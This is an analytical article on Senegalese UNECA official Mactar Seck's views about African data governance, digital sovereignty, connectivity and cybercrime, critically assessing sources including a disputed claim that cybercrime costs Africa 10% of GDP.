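# Mactar Seck on AI ethics, data governance and digital sovereignty in Africa

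## Who Mactar Seck is and where his views are recorded

Mactar Seck is a Senegalese telecommunications specialist who led technology and innovation work at the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (ECA or UNECA) until 2026. The commission, based in Addis Ababa, is the UN's regional body for Africa. It advises African states and the African Union (AU), through which those states adopt common strategies and treaties. Seck's work there included internet access, digital identity and cybersecurity. In interviews and forum sessions, he also gave his views on artificial intelligence (AI), mainly on who should control the data behind it and how strictly governments should regulate it.

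Seck has published little on AI under his own name. Most of his views are recorded in spoken remarks that someone else transcribed, translated or summarised, and he nearly always spoke as an official. This limits what a reader can safely attribute to him.

### Career

Seck started out in research, working from 1991 to 1993 at TDF-C2R, an engineering group within France Telecom, according to *Mactar Seck*, an entry in ICANNWiki, an online encyclopedia of internet governance. In *The ECA is laying the foundations for an African digital economy*, an interview with the journal *Global Africa*, Seck (2024) says he received a European patent there for a system that compresses data and images. In 1994 he joined Sonatel, Senegal's national telecoms operator, as a researcher. He took charge of forecasting and innovation in 1995, then ran the department of teleservices from 1996 to 1998. During those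 years he won a presidential prize for science and innovation, and in 1998 he became executive secretary of Senegal's High Council of Industry.

The dates come from the wiki, which is a secondary source. A speaker biography from the African IGF, a continental forum on internet policy, lists the same main positions. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so this is weak confirmation.

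His next post is better documented. In *Candidature au poste de membre du Comité de Règlement des radiocommunications*, Utsumi (2002) forwarded a letter dated 13 September 2002 to a conference of the International Telecommunication Union. Seck had signed it as Director General of the Agence de régulation des télécommunications (ART), Senegal's telecoms regulator. The letter is a routine nomination of a colleague for a seat on a radio regulations board, but it shows that Seck headed ART within nine months of the law that created the agency, which SenePlus' *À l'instar de Wade et Sall, Diomaye remet en cause l'indépendance* dates to 27 December 2001. Simard, in *Senegal*, describes ART's task as securing fair competition and settling disputes between operators. Sonatel, Seck's former employer, kept its monopoly until 20 July 2004, so in 2002 he was regulating a market that it still dominated.

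Seck then joined ECA, which credits him with "more than two decades" of service but gives no starting date. ICANNWiki describes him as an economic affairs officer in its sub-regional office for Eastern Africa, in Kigali, and lists him at workshops in Rwanda from May 2006. By 2024 he headed ECA's Innovation and Technology Section and coordinated a centre of excellence on digital identity, digital trade and the digital economy. He was also ECA's contact for two UN processes he often mentions. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) set UN goals for access to digital technology in the early 2000s, and the UN held a twenty-year review of it in 2025. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss internet policy. At the African IGF in Addis Ababa in November 2024, the Africa ICT Alliance (AfICTA) gave him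 its Africa ICT Champion award.

He was still at ECA in October 2025, when MWC Kigali's *Mactar Seck* listed him for a ministerial session on fiscal policy and digital transformation. He gave his farewell lecture, "From Opportunity to Risk: Are We Prepared for Africa's Technological Revolution?", in May 2026. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that he has taken a new post or published anything since leaving.

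### What ECA can do, and what it leaves to governments

ECA was established in 1958 and is one of the UN's five regional commissions (eLA Newsportal, *Digital inclusion for Africa*). The United Nations budget for 2006–07 gives its overall objective as assisting African countries and their development organisations. In practice it does research, gives advice and brings officials together. Its research includes the 2026 Economic Report on Africa, in which it argued for growth led by data and new technologies. It also holds an annual conference of African finance ministers. Keita (2026), in *CoM 2026, Committee of Experts*, told delegates that the 2026 theme was harnessing data and frontier technologies for economic transformation.

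ECA cannot make law. The AU can adopt treaties, but they bind only the states that ratify them, and national parliaments and regulators make the other laws and rules. This difference showed in June 2025, when ECA and the AU Commission, the Union's permanent secretariat, reported one after the other at the Internet Governance Forum. The captions appear in the Forum's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025). ECA's speaker described an online calculator that lets governments test how changes to telecoms taxes would affect GDP, broadband connections and jobs. ECA had gathered the data for 54 states but could only invite finance ministers to use the tool. He also reported support for national data frameworks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and Mozambique. The Commission's speaker listed, among other things, an implementation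 plan for the AU's AI strategy and a study of how AI would affect African economies, security and democracy.

Seck credits ECA with more influence than its formal powers would suggest. "In a sense, we are a think tank," he told *Global Africa*, explaining that ECA initiates or strongly supports many of the policies that the AU adopts. He gave the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), digital transformation and trade as examples. The claim is plausible, but he was describing his own employer, and he did not distinguish the policies ECA initiated from those it strongly supported, which is a much smaller role. He also said in the interview that ECA created Africa's regional economic communities, the blocs through which neighbouring states integrate their markets. States founded those blocs by treaty, even where ECA had pressed for them. His statements are therefore best read as claims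 that ECA was involved in AU policies. They do not establish that ECA, let alone Seck himself, was the author of any of them.

### His position in brief

Seck wants Africa to move from consuming digital technology to producing it. He thinks the continent has the people for this, since by his figures Africans will make up 42% of the world's young people by 2050, but lacks most of what they would need. Only 38% of Africans were online in 2024. He told Benamara (2025), in *Electricity, Infrastructure, and Inclusion*, that electricity comes first, because neither AI nor data centres can run without a reliable supply. He also wants young people trained, especially in AI, and networks protected so that cybercrime doesn't waste the money governments and companies put into them. He thinks African states should manage the data their people produce, which he links to digital sovereignty, a state's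 ability to make its own choices about technology. He also wants them to adopt common rules across the continent, but not rules so strict that they prevent new products. He sees governments as facilitators, with much of the investment coming from private companies.

*Data protection* means the rules on how others may collect, use and share personal data, and people's rights over that data, such as a patient's say over her medical file. *Data governance* is the wider set of laws, institutions and standards that determine who may hold, use, share and profit from data of any kind, including data that identifies nobody, such as crop surveys or shipping records. A country can therefore have a good data protection law but no policy on who profits from its crop surveys.

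*Harmonisation* means making national laws and standards compatible, though not necessarily identical, so that services and data can cross borders. ECA's speaker at the 2025 forum gave payments as an example. Africa has around 130 digital payment systems, and he said that their lack of interoperability holds back trade between countries. A trader may have a working payment app and still be unable to pay a supplier in a neighbouring country.

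### The *Global Africa* interview

The December 2024 interview is the best single source for Seck's views. Ibrahima Kane, a jurist, and Mame-Penda Ba, the journal's editor-in-chief, asked the questions, and Seck answered at length about ECA, infrastructure, research and sovereignty. The journal prints his answers in full under his name and lists him as the author.

It exists in English and French, and the versions do not quite match. In English, Seck says that 2.6% of Africans were online in "the year 2000". The French version, Seck (2024), *La CEA bâtit les bases d'une économie numérique africaine créatrice d'innovations*, gives the same figure for "the 2000s". The French is probably right, because Digital Watch's *Africa reflects on 20 years of WSIS at IGF 2025* (2025) reports him giving 2.6% for 2005. The English version describes ECA as creating "an African Research Universities Alliance",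 which is the name of a network that universities set up themselves, while the French mentions only an alliance of African universities. More importantly, Seck expects in the English version that Africa will be able to claim digital sovereignty "by 2030", and in the French that it will be able to do so before 2030 ("avant 2030"). These differences do not change his argument, but they are a reason to check both texts before quoting a date or an organisation's name. The overstatement about the regional economic communities appears in both versions, so translation does not explain it.

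Even the citation printed in the margin of the English version gives the wrong title, that of an article on the attention economy, so anyone who copies it will send readers to the wrong piece.

### Press interviews and captions

Benamara's article comes from a video interview at GITEX Africa, a technology trade fair, in the spring of 2025. It is useful on electricity, data centres and cross-border rules. Most of it is the journalist's paraphrase, with a few direct quotations. One of them has Seck saying that "around 500 billion people" lack legal identification, which is impossible because the world has about eight billion people.

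He meant 500 million. In the captions of another session, the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum 5 Bridging Digital Divide for Inclusive Growth Under the GDC* (2025), he says "700 million" and immediately corrects it to 500 million. ECA's speaker at the AU forum also gave 500 million, and used 700 million for the number of Africans without electricity, which may explain the slip.

The IGF warns above each captioned transcript that it may be incomplete or inaccurate and is not an authoritative record. Question marks replace some names and phrases, and remarks in French are often omitted, with only a note that the speaker was not using English. In the AU forum's transcript, ECA appears as the "Digital Commission For Africa" and its speaker, almost certainly Seck, is unnamed. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* calls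 him "Maktar Sek" and gives his title as "Chief Digital Officer", which ECA did not use for him. A search for Seck's name would therefore miss one of his longer statements from that year.

Summaries can also change the meaning. In *Global Africa*, Seck says that cybercrime represents 10% of Africa's GDP. Digital Watch's report on the WSIS review quotes him as saying that "Cybersecurity costs Africa 10% of its GDP", which would attribute the expense to protection against cybercrime rather than to the crime itself. This comparison doesn't test whether the 10% figure is accurate. The fuller text is the better source for his wording, and a number that appears only in captions or in a journalist's paraphrase needs a second source.

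### Speaking for ECA, and speaking for others

In the *Global Africa* interview, Seck presents the warning against overly strict regulation of AI as ECA's view, describing what the commission "advocates" and "emphasizes". He begins his forecast about sovereignty by 2030 with "I am confident". He presumably agreed with both, and there is no record of him dissenting from an ECA position. But other officials could have given the warning, and did in part. Hanan Morsy (2026), closing an experts' meeting at the finance ministers' conference, called for data sovereignty, robust domestic legislation and strong cybersecurity in terms close to his. Where his statements overlap with hers, the safest reading is that Seck was stating ECA policy.

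Moderating a panel is even weaker evidence of what Seck believes. At the 2025 session on the digital divide, he chaired a panel of ministers and officials. A speaker from Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, called for a model of AI driven by the African private sector and warned against rigid regulation. Seck thanked him for his account of Smart Africa's work, but he thanked everybody, so it would be wrong to treat the whole speech as Seck's view, even though he has said similar things about regulation. His own priorities come through when he interrupts. After one panellist had talked at length about paying for digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments), Seck remarked that the panellist still hadn't said where the money would come from. He also pressed the panel to agree on one joint project before the session ended.

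In the Internet Governance Forum's *OF 46 Africa in CyberDiplomacy* (2024), Seck opens with his own statement on why cybersecurity matters to Africa, which counts as his view. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Award Event 78 Digital Governance inAfrica* (2024), he introduces a discussion among other speakers. He was also a panellist at a French-language round table on regulating AI. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #37 Digital and AI Regulation in La Francophonie* summarises that round table, but a summary of a panel is a poor basis for quoting any one panellist.

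Seck's farewell lecture should be the richest source for his views, since he had 40 minutes and a subject of his own. UNECA's *Farewell Lecture & Tribute* preserves it as a video without a transcript. ECA's written account names the lecture's themes but not the reasoning behind them, and the page's first stated aim is to celebrate his legacy. UNECA's *Mactar's Farewell Lecture Agenda* lists seven discussants with five minutes each, including the head of Smart Africa and the founder of AfICTA, who had presented his award eighteen months earlier. The record is therefore useful for learning what Seck thought important at the end of his career, but it does little to test whether he was right.

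### A warning that is not his

The warning that AI could bring a "digital colonization" of Africa, with foreign companies feeding on African data and leaving local actors out, comes from Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, not Seck. Ndiaye gave it in a UN News interview that appears in Global Issues' *AI Expert Warns of 'Digital Colonization' in Africa* (2024). The two men are easy to confuse because both are Senegalese, have worked with the UN and talk about who gains from African data. But Ndiaye is an academic, and Fudan University's *Seydina Moussa Ndiaye* (2026) describes him as the director of an AI research group at Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University in Senegal, a member of the UN's 38-person advisory body on AI and a core expert in the drafting of the AU's strategy. Seck's language on the subject is milder. He calls data the "new oil" and talks about the value and jobs that managing it well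 could bring.

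## Control of African data and digital sovereignty

Seck's call for African control of data could mean any of three things, and a government can achieve one without the others. Suppose an African health ministry keeps its patients' records in Europe, in a data centre that an American company owns and runs. The government then persuades the company to build a centre in the country's capital and move the records there.

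*Data localisation* is a requirement that organisations store or process data inside a country or region. The move fully satisfies such a requirement if no backup or processing stays in Europe, regardless of who owns the building.

*Data sovereignty* is a state's effective authority over the data that its people and institutions produce, wherever the data is. By moving its records from Europe, the ministry has gained some authority, because a local court can now give orders to the people who run the machines. But the company is still subject to American law. In *Digital Sovereignty in Africa*, a brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Soulé (2024) notes that the CLOUD Act obliges US companies to disclose data on request wherever they store it. The company may also hold the encryption keys, without which nobody can read the records. CircleID's *Africa's data sovereignty is not about where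 data lives*, an opinion piece, argues that a state has little control over data on its own soil if foreigners own the platform, manage the keys and control the software. The ministry would gain more authority by taking over the keys than by moving the records, and it could have done that while the records were in Europe.

*Digital sovereignty* is a state's wider ability to make its own choices about data, infrastructure, platforms, skills and rules. The move hardly affects it, because the ministry still depends on the same company and software, and its own engineers still can't run the system. If the government signed a twenty-year exclusive contract to get the centre built, it has fewer choices than before.

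Soulé finds that African governments and regional lenders often treat localisation as if it were digital sovereignty. Seck's remarks are too brief to show whether he does. In the captions of IGF's *Award Event 78 Digital Governance in Africa-Post-Summit of the Future* (2024), he says "we need to govern our data" to achieve digital sovereignty, and he told *Global Africa* that managing data effectively would ensure it. He doesn't say in either place who would have to control what. He wants data centres in Africa, but he doesn't ask for a law forcing companies to use them in either the journal interview or Benamara's article.

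### The "new oil" argument

Seck's case for African data has to be pieced together from those two interviews. He describes data as the "new oil", a strategic resource, but African data centres host only a small fraction of the data that Africans produce. Managing data well creates value and jobs, and he implies that these now go to those who manage it elsewhere. In his view, African states therefore need local data centres, trained people, intellectual property protection to encourage research, and rules to protect themselves.

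The comparison with oil is misleading in one important way, because using data doesn't use it up. A crop survey can serve a seed company, an insurer and a university at the same time, and the ministry that carried it out still has it. A country may still lose the chance to profit if a company collects data and keeps everyone else out. Guarding data like an oil reserve can also reduce its value. In *Bulelani Jili*, an interview from the University of Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, Jili says that the free movement of data helps African firms and agencies to reuse it, and that restrictions make them lose business opportunities.

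The comparison between data and oil works better for processing. When a country exports crude oil and imports petrol, the profit from refining stays abroad. Similarly, a country whose data goes into a foreign company's product may end up paying for that product. This supports Seck's emphasis on managing data rather than just possessing it.

It is unclear how much data Africa has. *Africa pushes for data sovereignty and digital Independence* (2026), in the UN magazine Africa Renewal, puts the continent's share of the world's data below 1%, although it has nearly 20% of the world's people. But at the 2025 session on the digital divide that Seck chaired, an Egyptian member of parliament claimed, without giving evidence, that Africa had the largest datasets in the world, according to the Internet Governance Forum captions. If the figure below 1% is roughly right, African data is valuable because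 it is scarce, and a company that wants to serve Hausa speakers or predict maize yields in Malawi can't easily replace it with data from elsewhere.

Seck gives no figure to support his premise about hosting, at least in Benamara's paraphrase. Soulé cites a 2021 Nigerian press report that 70% of the country's government agencies kept their data in cloud storage overseas. This figure covers only Nigeria's public sector, but it is consistent with Seck's description.

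His expectation about jobs is weaker. The Oxford School of Global and Area Studies' *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* says Chinese firms often build Africa's infrastructure, US companies control most of the platforms, and African workers do lower-value tasks such as labelling data. It argues that training won't change this unless countries also come to own platforms and control data. Seck asks for more than training, but he doesn't explain how African companies would come to own the platforms, so a country could follow much of his advice and still end up with more people doing lower-value work.

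### Electricity and connectivity

Seck's first precondition is electricity. He told Benamara that African countries could ease shortages by pooling their supplies, as Nigeria does when it sells power to its neighbours, and by developing solar, wind, hydrogen and nuclear energy. Soulé points out that several governments that still struggle to provide reliable power and fast connections are already trying to make companies store data locally. A ministry that stores its records locally before the power supply is reliable may be unable to open them during a power cut.

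At the 2024 forum session, an ECA researcher presented a statistical study in which better energy supply and information technology were both associated with higher human development, a measure that combines health, education and living standards. The captions give 15 countries, but 1,150 observations over 23 years would require 50, so the captioner probably misheard "fifty". Seck concluded that energy and technology had to develop together. That is sensible, but the study compared each of them with human development and did not test whether electricity improves technology. Countries may also buy more of both as they grow richer.

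Seck's main figure for connectivity, that 38% of Africans were online in 2024, is sound and matches the one given by ITU (2024), the UN agency for digital technologies. *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (ITU, 2025) puts Africa at 36% for 2025. The drop probably doesn't mean that Africans went offline, because ITU revises earlier estimates as new data arrives (ITU, 2026). ITU's November announcement of the 2026 figures gives 76% for the world and 32% for low-income countries, but no separate figure for Africa. ITU also counts Egypt, Morocco and several other African countries among the Arab States, where 70% were online in 2025, so the share for the whole continent is probably somewhat higher than the one Seck quotes.

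Seck's baseline of 2.6% internet use is for 2005, the year he gives in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #29 Multistakeholder Engagement in Africa's WSIS+20 Review* (2025). The English version of the journal interview wrongly dates it to 2000. ITWeb's *Africa sees strong Internet growth* (2018) reports an ITU estimate of 2.1% for 2005, and use is very unlikely to have been higher five years earlier. Seck's figure is slightly above that estimate, but the difference is tiny compared with the rise to 38%.

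He put the figure for rural areas at 25% in the journal interview, 28% at the forum that same month and 23% when he spoke to Benamara the following spring. The last two come from captions and a journalist's paraphrase, so the errors may not be his. All three support his point that rural Africans are less likely to be online.

More networks alone wouldn't bring everybody online. allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026) reports a study by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, which found that mobile broadband covered 92% of Africa's population but only 28% used mobile internet on a device of their own, leaving 64% who were covered but did not. GSMA blames the price of devices, poor digital skills and a lack of local content. Its members sell mobile services and would gain from cheaper phones, but the gap is so wide that Seck's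 call for investment in infrastructure can address only part of the problem, and his call for training addresses another part.

Seck also told *Global Africa* that the continent represents "only 0.1% of global platforms" and less than 1% of technology research. He named no source for either figure, and both are too vague to check. Platforms could mean the number of companies, their users or their market value, and research could mean spending, papers or patents. The figures show how far behind he thinks Africa is, but they are not usable as measurements.

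### What a local data centre can and cannot do

Senegal has already tried something similar to the health ministry's move. In 2021 the government transferred data and digital platforms from servers abroad to a centre in Senegal that the Chinese company Huawei had built with a Chinese loan. Soulé quotes the head of the state's digital agency as saying that this would "definitively resolve the issue of its digital sovereignty". She doubts it, and recalls reports that servers at the AU's Chinese-built headquarters in Addis Ababa secretly sent confidential data to Shanghai every night. If the reports are right, the AU couldn't keep its data private even in its own building. This doesn't show that Huawei took anything from Senegal, but it does show why a government must be able to inspect the equipment that holds its data, as well as know where it is.

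Cost makes foreign dependence hard to avoid. Africa Renewal reports that the head of Africa Data Centres, which builds such facilities, told an ECA meeting in Tangier in April 2026 that Africa needed ten times its present capacity. He has an interest in saying so, but Soulé also expects heavy construction, with an estimated 700 new facilities over a decade. She adds that poor power and connectivity deter all but the largest investors. Seck wants private companies to share the cost with governments, but many of the companies able to do so are foreign. A state that builds a local data centre to end its foreign dependence may therefore still rely on foreign companies.

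Smaller countries could instead use "data embassies", which participants in Tangier proposed. These would let a country store its data securely in another country and keep legal authority over it. The country would give up storing the data at home to strengthen its sovereignty over it. The host would have to respect that authority even in a dispute, and the connection between the two countries would have to be fast and hard to cut.

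Another objection is that moving data home may make it easier for a government to spy on its own citizens. A government that wants to read messages or medical files held abroad by a foreign company has to persuade the company or a foreign court, but if the company moves them home, it may be able to order local staff to hand them over. Motolani Peltola, a researcher whom Soulé quotes, lists censorship and surveillance among the reasons for localisation laws, although she thinks the main reasons are more often data protection and economic development. The Southern Africa Litigation Centre argues that people need legal safeguards against their own governments as well as against large US technology companies. Seck does not discuss this danger in *Global Africa*. His phrase "digital sovereignty" leaves open whether citizens or only officials would gain control, which is a serious omission in a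 country with weak courts.

These objections don't rule out localising some data. Soulé herself recommends keeping sensitive government data, such as electoral records, inside the country while building the skills to look after it. Mozambique's digital minister said in Tangier that governments must decide which data to keep in the country and which they can share. A health ministry, for example, might keep files that name patients under its own control and publish malaria counts by district for anyone to use.

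The AU's Data Policy Framework gives governments recommendations on such choices. According to the Southern Africa Litigation Centre, its aims include awareness of privacy, research, trust in how organisations handle data, and states' sovereignty and ownership. Soulé values the framework's emphasis on consulting everyone affected and using data in the public interest, and she hopes it will help data move between African countries. *Beyond Borders* (2025), a preprint on data embassies, reports that more than 40 African countries have data protection laws and over ten do not. It finds that the framework has not yet produced common arrangements for transferring data, and that non-personal data, such as crop surveys, remains largely unregulated. This is a problem for Seck's argument because much of the "new oil" is non-personal data.

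### Ndiaye's argument about foreign companies

Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, the Senegalese academic who warned of "digital colonization", is more specific than Seck about who holds African data. He told UN News that multinationals own most of the data now generated in Africa and develop their infrastructure elsewhere, and that most African AI experts also work abroad. With the data and the experts, those companies can sell their systems across the continent and leave no room for local ones. He also fears that companies will test new technology on Africans where regulation is weak.

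Seck's argument depends on his claim about ownership, for which he offers no figure, and on local companies being unable to catch up. It doesn't require data to be like oil, since Africans might keep a copy of every record and still be unable to match a product that a foreign company built with its own copy.

Ndiaye goes further than Seck on localisation. He told Rutkowska, a researcher at the policy network Apolitical, that Africa needs a continental legal framework to keep data collected there in Africa. He added that sovereignty also means using the data to build African solutions, and that no country can stand up to the big technology companies alone. Both men want Africa to produce technology as well as buy it. They differ mainly in their view of governments. Seck is encouraged by growing awareness among African states, whereas Ndiaye complains that many national AI strategies are never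 carried out, and says that without implementation "we cannot truly talk about sovereignty".

### The 2030 forecast

Kane and Ba raised a similar objection in *Global Africa*, asking Seck how African states could claim sovereignty when they could not produce the infrastructure on which the digital economy depends. Seck called this a crucial point and supported it with his figures on platforms and research, but replied, "You have to start somewhere." He said African states now understood that they needed digital sovereignty, and ECA was helping them with training, intellectual property and regulation. It would take time, but he was confident that Africa could claim digital sovereignty by 2030, "when the Sustainable Development Goals are achieved".

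The reply gives a good reason to begin but little support for the date. Awareness alone is not enough to build a data centre, and Seck names no milestones between 2024 and 2030. He also ties the forecast to the UN's development goals, which include ending poverty and hunger, as if they were certain to be met.

He doesn't say what would count as success either. A government can claim sovereignty whenever it likes, as Senegal's digital agency did. A more useful test would be whether, by 2030, a typical African government could move its health records to another supplier without losing them or shutting down its clinics. It would also need to be able to decide who holds the encryption keys, have its own engineers run the system, and enforce a court order against a foreign platform. It would not have to manufacture its own chips, which hardly any country can do, but it would need a real alternative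 when a supplier raised its prices or refused to obey the law. Because Seck spoke of Africa, success in Kenya and Morocco alone wouldn't be enough.

The Cotonou Declaration, adopted at an African meeting in Benin in 2025, proposes an annual index of digital performance. According to Benin's representative at the forum session transcribed by Digital Watch, the index would cover broadband, skills, adoption, cybersecurity and inclusion. These are mostly Seck's preconditions. A country could improve in all five areas while foreign companies ran all its data centres, so the index would need to include some measure of control before it could be used to test his forecast.

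By 2026 the signs were mixed at best. ECA's *African leaders champion sovereign data to strengthen economic security and continental integration* (2026) reports that leaders in Tangier had signalled a "decisive shift" from consuming digital systems to designing them. Seck had called for much the same change at the adoption of the Cotonou Declaration, according to allAfrica's *Why Digital Sovereignty Matters for Africa*. But Botswana's vice president told the Tangier meeting that results still lagged behind policy, and ECA's *Farewell Lecture Mactar Seck* lists an "implementation gap" among the subjects of Seck's lecture that year. Some governments may gain real control over their most sensitive records by 2030, but digital sovereignty for the whole continent by then looks very unlikely.

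### Bias from missing data

AI systems trained on little African data tend to work worse for African users, and African control of data would not by itself solve this problem. A language model learns by predicting text and correcting its errors. If only one training sentence in a hundred thousand is in Wolof, mistakes in Wolof hardly affect the model's overall score, so training does little to correct them. Developers may miss these mistakes if their tests also contain little Wolof. Speech software can fail in a similar way with accents that are rare in its training data, so a nurse in rural Senegal may have to repeat herself to a system that transcribes a doctor in Paris correctly the first time.

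Seck said at the 2024 forum session that AI's ethical problems needed attention, but he did not mention bias there or in *Global Africa*. The speaker from Smart Africa raised the issue of bias at the 2025 session. He pointed to the continent's more than 2,000 languages and said that Africans needed to know where bias in algorithms came from.

Sandra Makumbirofa, an economist at Research ICT Africa, had made the argument more fully at an ECA panel in March 2024. ECA's *Africa needs effective policies and infrastructure to prosper from artificial intelligence* (2024) reports her as saying that AI models are trained without African countries' data, so foreign systems lack African context and Africans can't use them as efficiently. The claim that African data is missing altogether is too strong, since models learn from some African text. ECA's account also doesn't measure how much worse the systems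 perform, which will vary with the language and the task.

If African governments keep their data from foreign developers, the foreign models that Africans already use may stay poor at African languages, but if they share it freely, the profits from better models may go abroad. As a compromise, Ndiaye suggests training open-source models further on African data. This would be much cheaper than building a model from scratch, and the data could stay under African control. It would still require computing power, reliable electricity and enough text or speech in each language, which someone would first have to collect.

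## Cybersecurity and the wider list of AI risks

Seck told *Global Africa* that all of Africa's investments in digital technology risk being "rendered useless" without effective measures against cybercrime. He said the threat extends beyond data breaches to state sovereignty, terrorism and the stability of nations.

He gave no examples, but recent attacks show how this could happen. According to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, stopped Nigeria's customs service from clearing cargo at the country's major ports in August 2025. The attack led to an estimated $18 million in storage fees. Such attacks may also make people distrust a service and stop using it. If traders go back to paper forms, the government loses much of what it gained by putting customs online.

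The same month, a suspected ransomware attack compromised the systems that monitor Uganda's national power grid, but the operator restored service from backups. A government that needs a criminal group's permission to run its power grid has lost some of its digital sovereignty. The link to terrorism is weaker because Seck didn't name a group or an attack.

Seck's remarks often run together three different things: cybercrime, cybersecurity and data protection. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, divides cybercrime into attacks on machines and data, such as hacking, and older crimes that technology makes easier, such as fraud. Cybersecurity means protecting networks, devices and data against attack. A hospital with excellent cybersecurity can still break data protection law by selling its patients' files to an insurer,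 and a fraudster who persuades a pensioner to send him money commits a cybercrime without breaking into any network. Online scams are the cybercrime that African countries report most often, so better-protected networks would prevent only some of the losses Seck has in mind.

### The claim that cybercrime costs 10% of GDP

Seck's main evidence is that cybercrime costs Africa 10% of its GDP. He was using the figure by November 2022, according to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Cybersecurity for Development in the 4IR* (2022), and he repeated it in 2024 and 2025. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #46 Africa in CyberDiplomacy* (2024), he first stated it as a fact, then said slightly more cautiously that cybercrime "could cost around 10%".

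The figure seems to go back to INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report* (2021), which credits Serianu, a Kenyan cybersecurity company, with finding that cybercrime had reduced Africa's GDP by more than 10%, at an estimated cost of $4.12 billion. Its footnote cites *Rights group launches tool to stem cybercrime in Africa* (2021), a news article about a website where people can report violations of their digital rights. That article gives Serianu's $4.12 billion estimate but no percentage of GDP. The percentage may come from a Serianu document that INTERPOL didn't cite, or it may be a mistake.

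ECA then began citing itself. UNECA's *ECA launches the Guideline for a Model Law on Cybersecurity* (2022) says that poor preparedness costs African states 10% of GDP on average, and cites "ECA, 2022". UNECA's *Cybersecurity at the Center of Digital Transformation in Africa* (2023), a concept note for a session that Seck moderated, repeats the figure and cites the 2022 news story. The same paragraph says that Africa loses $4 billion a year to cybercrime.

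ITWeb's *Africa commits to Lomé Declaration on Cybersecurity* reports that cybercrime cost Africa 10% of its GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. These two figures can't both be right, because $4.12 billion would be 10% of GDP only if the whole continent's economy were worth about $41 billion, which is less than Kenya's alone. The same article projects that Africa's digital economy would be worth $180 billion by 2025, or 5.02% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $3.6 trillion. Ten per cent of that is $360 billion, twice the projected value of the digital economy, while $4.12 billion is only about 0.1%. The 5.02% is probably a misprint, since African Business' *Growing cybercrime demands firm African response* (2022) gives 5.2%, but that would still imply a GDP of about $3.5 trillion. Africa's economy was smaller in 2021 than in the 2025 projection, but not by enough to reconcile the two cybercrime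 figures.

Seck's own section had figures that should have made him doubt the claim. He coordinated UNECA's *Cybersecurity for Development in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), a study by the consultant Jimson Olufuye, and he was introducing its findings when he used the 10% figure in November 2022. The study puts total published losses in 40 African countries from 2011 to 2021 at $20 billion. It estimates that this was less than a tenth of the true amount, because the law often doesn't require victims to disclose attacks. Multiplying by ten gives about $18 billion a year. The true figure could be higher, but it would reach $360 billion a year only if the published data included about one dollar in every 200 lost.

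The table compares these estimates with a GDP of $3.6 trillion. Using one GDP figure for every year makes the older losses look slightly smaller than they were.

| Estimate | Amount per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Seck's claim | $360 billion | 10% |
| Serianu's figure in INTERPOL, 2021 | $4.12 billion | 0.1% |
| Published losses in UNECA, 2011–2021 | $1.8 billion | 0.05% |
| The same losses multiplied by ten | $18 billion | 0.5% |
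| Direct damage in INTERPOL, 2025 | at least $5 billion | 0.1% |
| That damage plus spending on cybersecurity | about $20 billion | 0.6% |

Worldwide estimates also make 10% implausible. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals, then added global spending on defence against cybercrime. If Seck were right, Africa would bear more than two-thirds of the central estimate, with only about 3% of the world's economy. Lukosiute and colleagues also warn that companies selling cybersecurity may publish inflated figures to gain publicity. Serianu is such a company, and INTERPOL also cites its work for the 2026 figure of $5 billion, but both dollar estimates are far smaller than the loss Seck's 10% implies.

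The 10% figure is almost certainly wrong, probably by a factor of at least ten. Seck could reply that it includes indirect losses, such as investments that companies never made because they feared an attack, which Lukosiute and colleagues leave out because they are so hard to measure. But indirect losses would have to be many times larger than all the others combined, and none of the ECA documents that repeat the figure shows how it was calculated.

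### What remains of the argument

A loss of 0.1% to 0.6% of GDP is still billions of dollars a year, and it falls heavily on people who can't afford it. INTERPOL reports that criminals in Kenya took an estimated $3.8 million from mobile wallets in 2025 by SIM swapping, in which a fraudster has a victim's phone number moved to his own SIM card. That total is too small to notice in national accounts, but a single theft could be disastrous for a market trader who keeps all her savings on her phone. An attack on a port or power grid can also do damage out of proportion to the money criminals collect.

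Damage of $5 billion is under 3% of the $180 billion that Seck expected the digital economy to be worth, which is too little to support the idea that cybercrime threatens to make all digital investment useless. It is a good reason to include security in the budget of every digital project, but not to put cybersecurity ahead of electricity or schools, which a loss of 10% of GDP might justify.

The study that Seck coordinated also argues that a 10% rise in a country's cybersecurity score raises GDP per person by between 0.66% and 5.4%, but this argument is no more reliable. The study first estimates that a 10% rise in internet use raises GDP per person by between 1% and 8.2%, then finds a correlation of 0.66 between internet use and cybersecurity. Multiplying 1% and 8.2% by 0.66 gives the range it reports for cybersecurity, and the figures for Asia and Latin America fit the same pattern. But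 a correlation only shows how closely two things move together, so it can't be used in this way to work out how much one changes the other. Richer countries may simply buy better security. The researchers also had to fill in cybersecurity scores for seven of the eleven years. A reviewer at the launch, whom the Internet Governance Forum captions don't name, warned that most of the correlations were weak and did not show cause and effect.

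World Bank (2024) research better supports Seck's general point. It finds that developing countries could raise GDP per person by reducing cyber incidents, partly because security builds trust and encourages innovation. The research relies on millions of online articles, so it probably misses many attacks that nobody wrote about.

### The Lomé Declaration, the Togo centre and the model law

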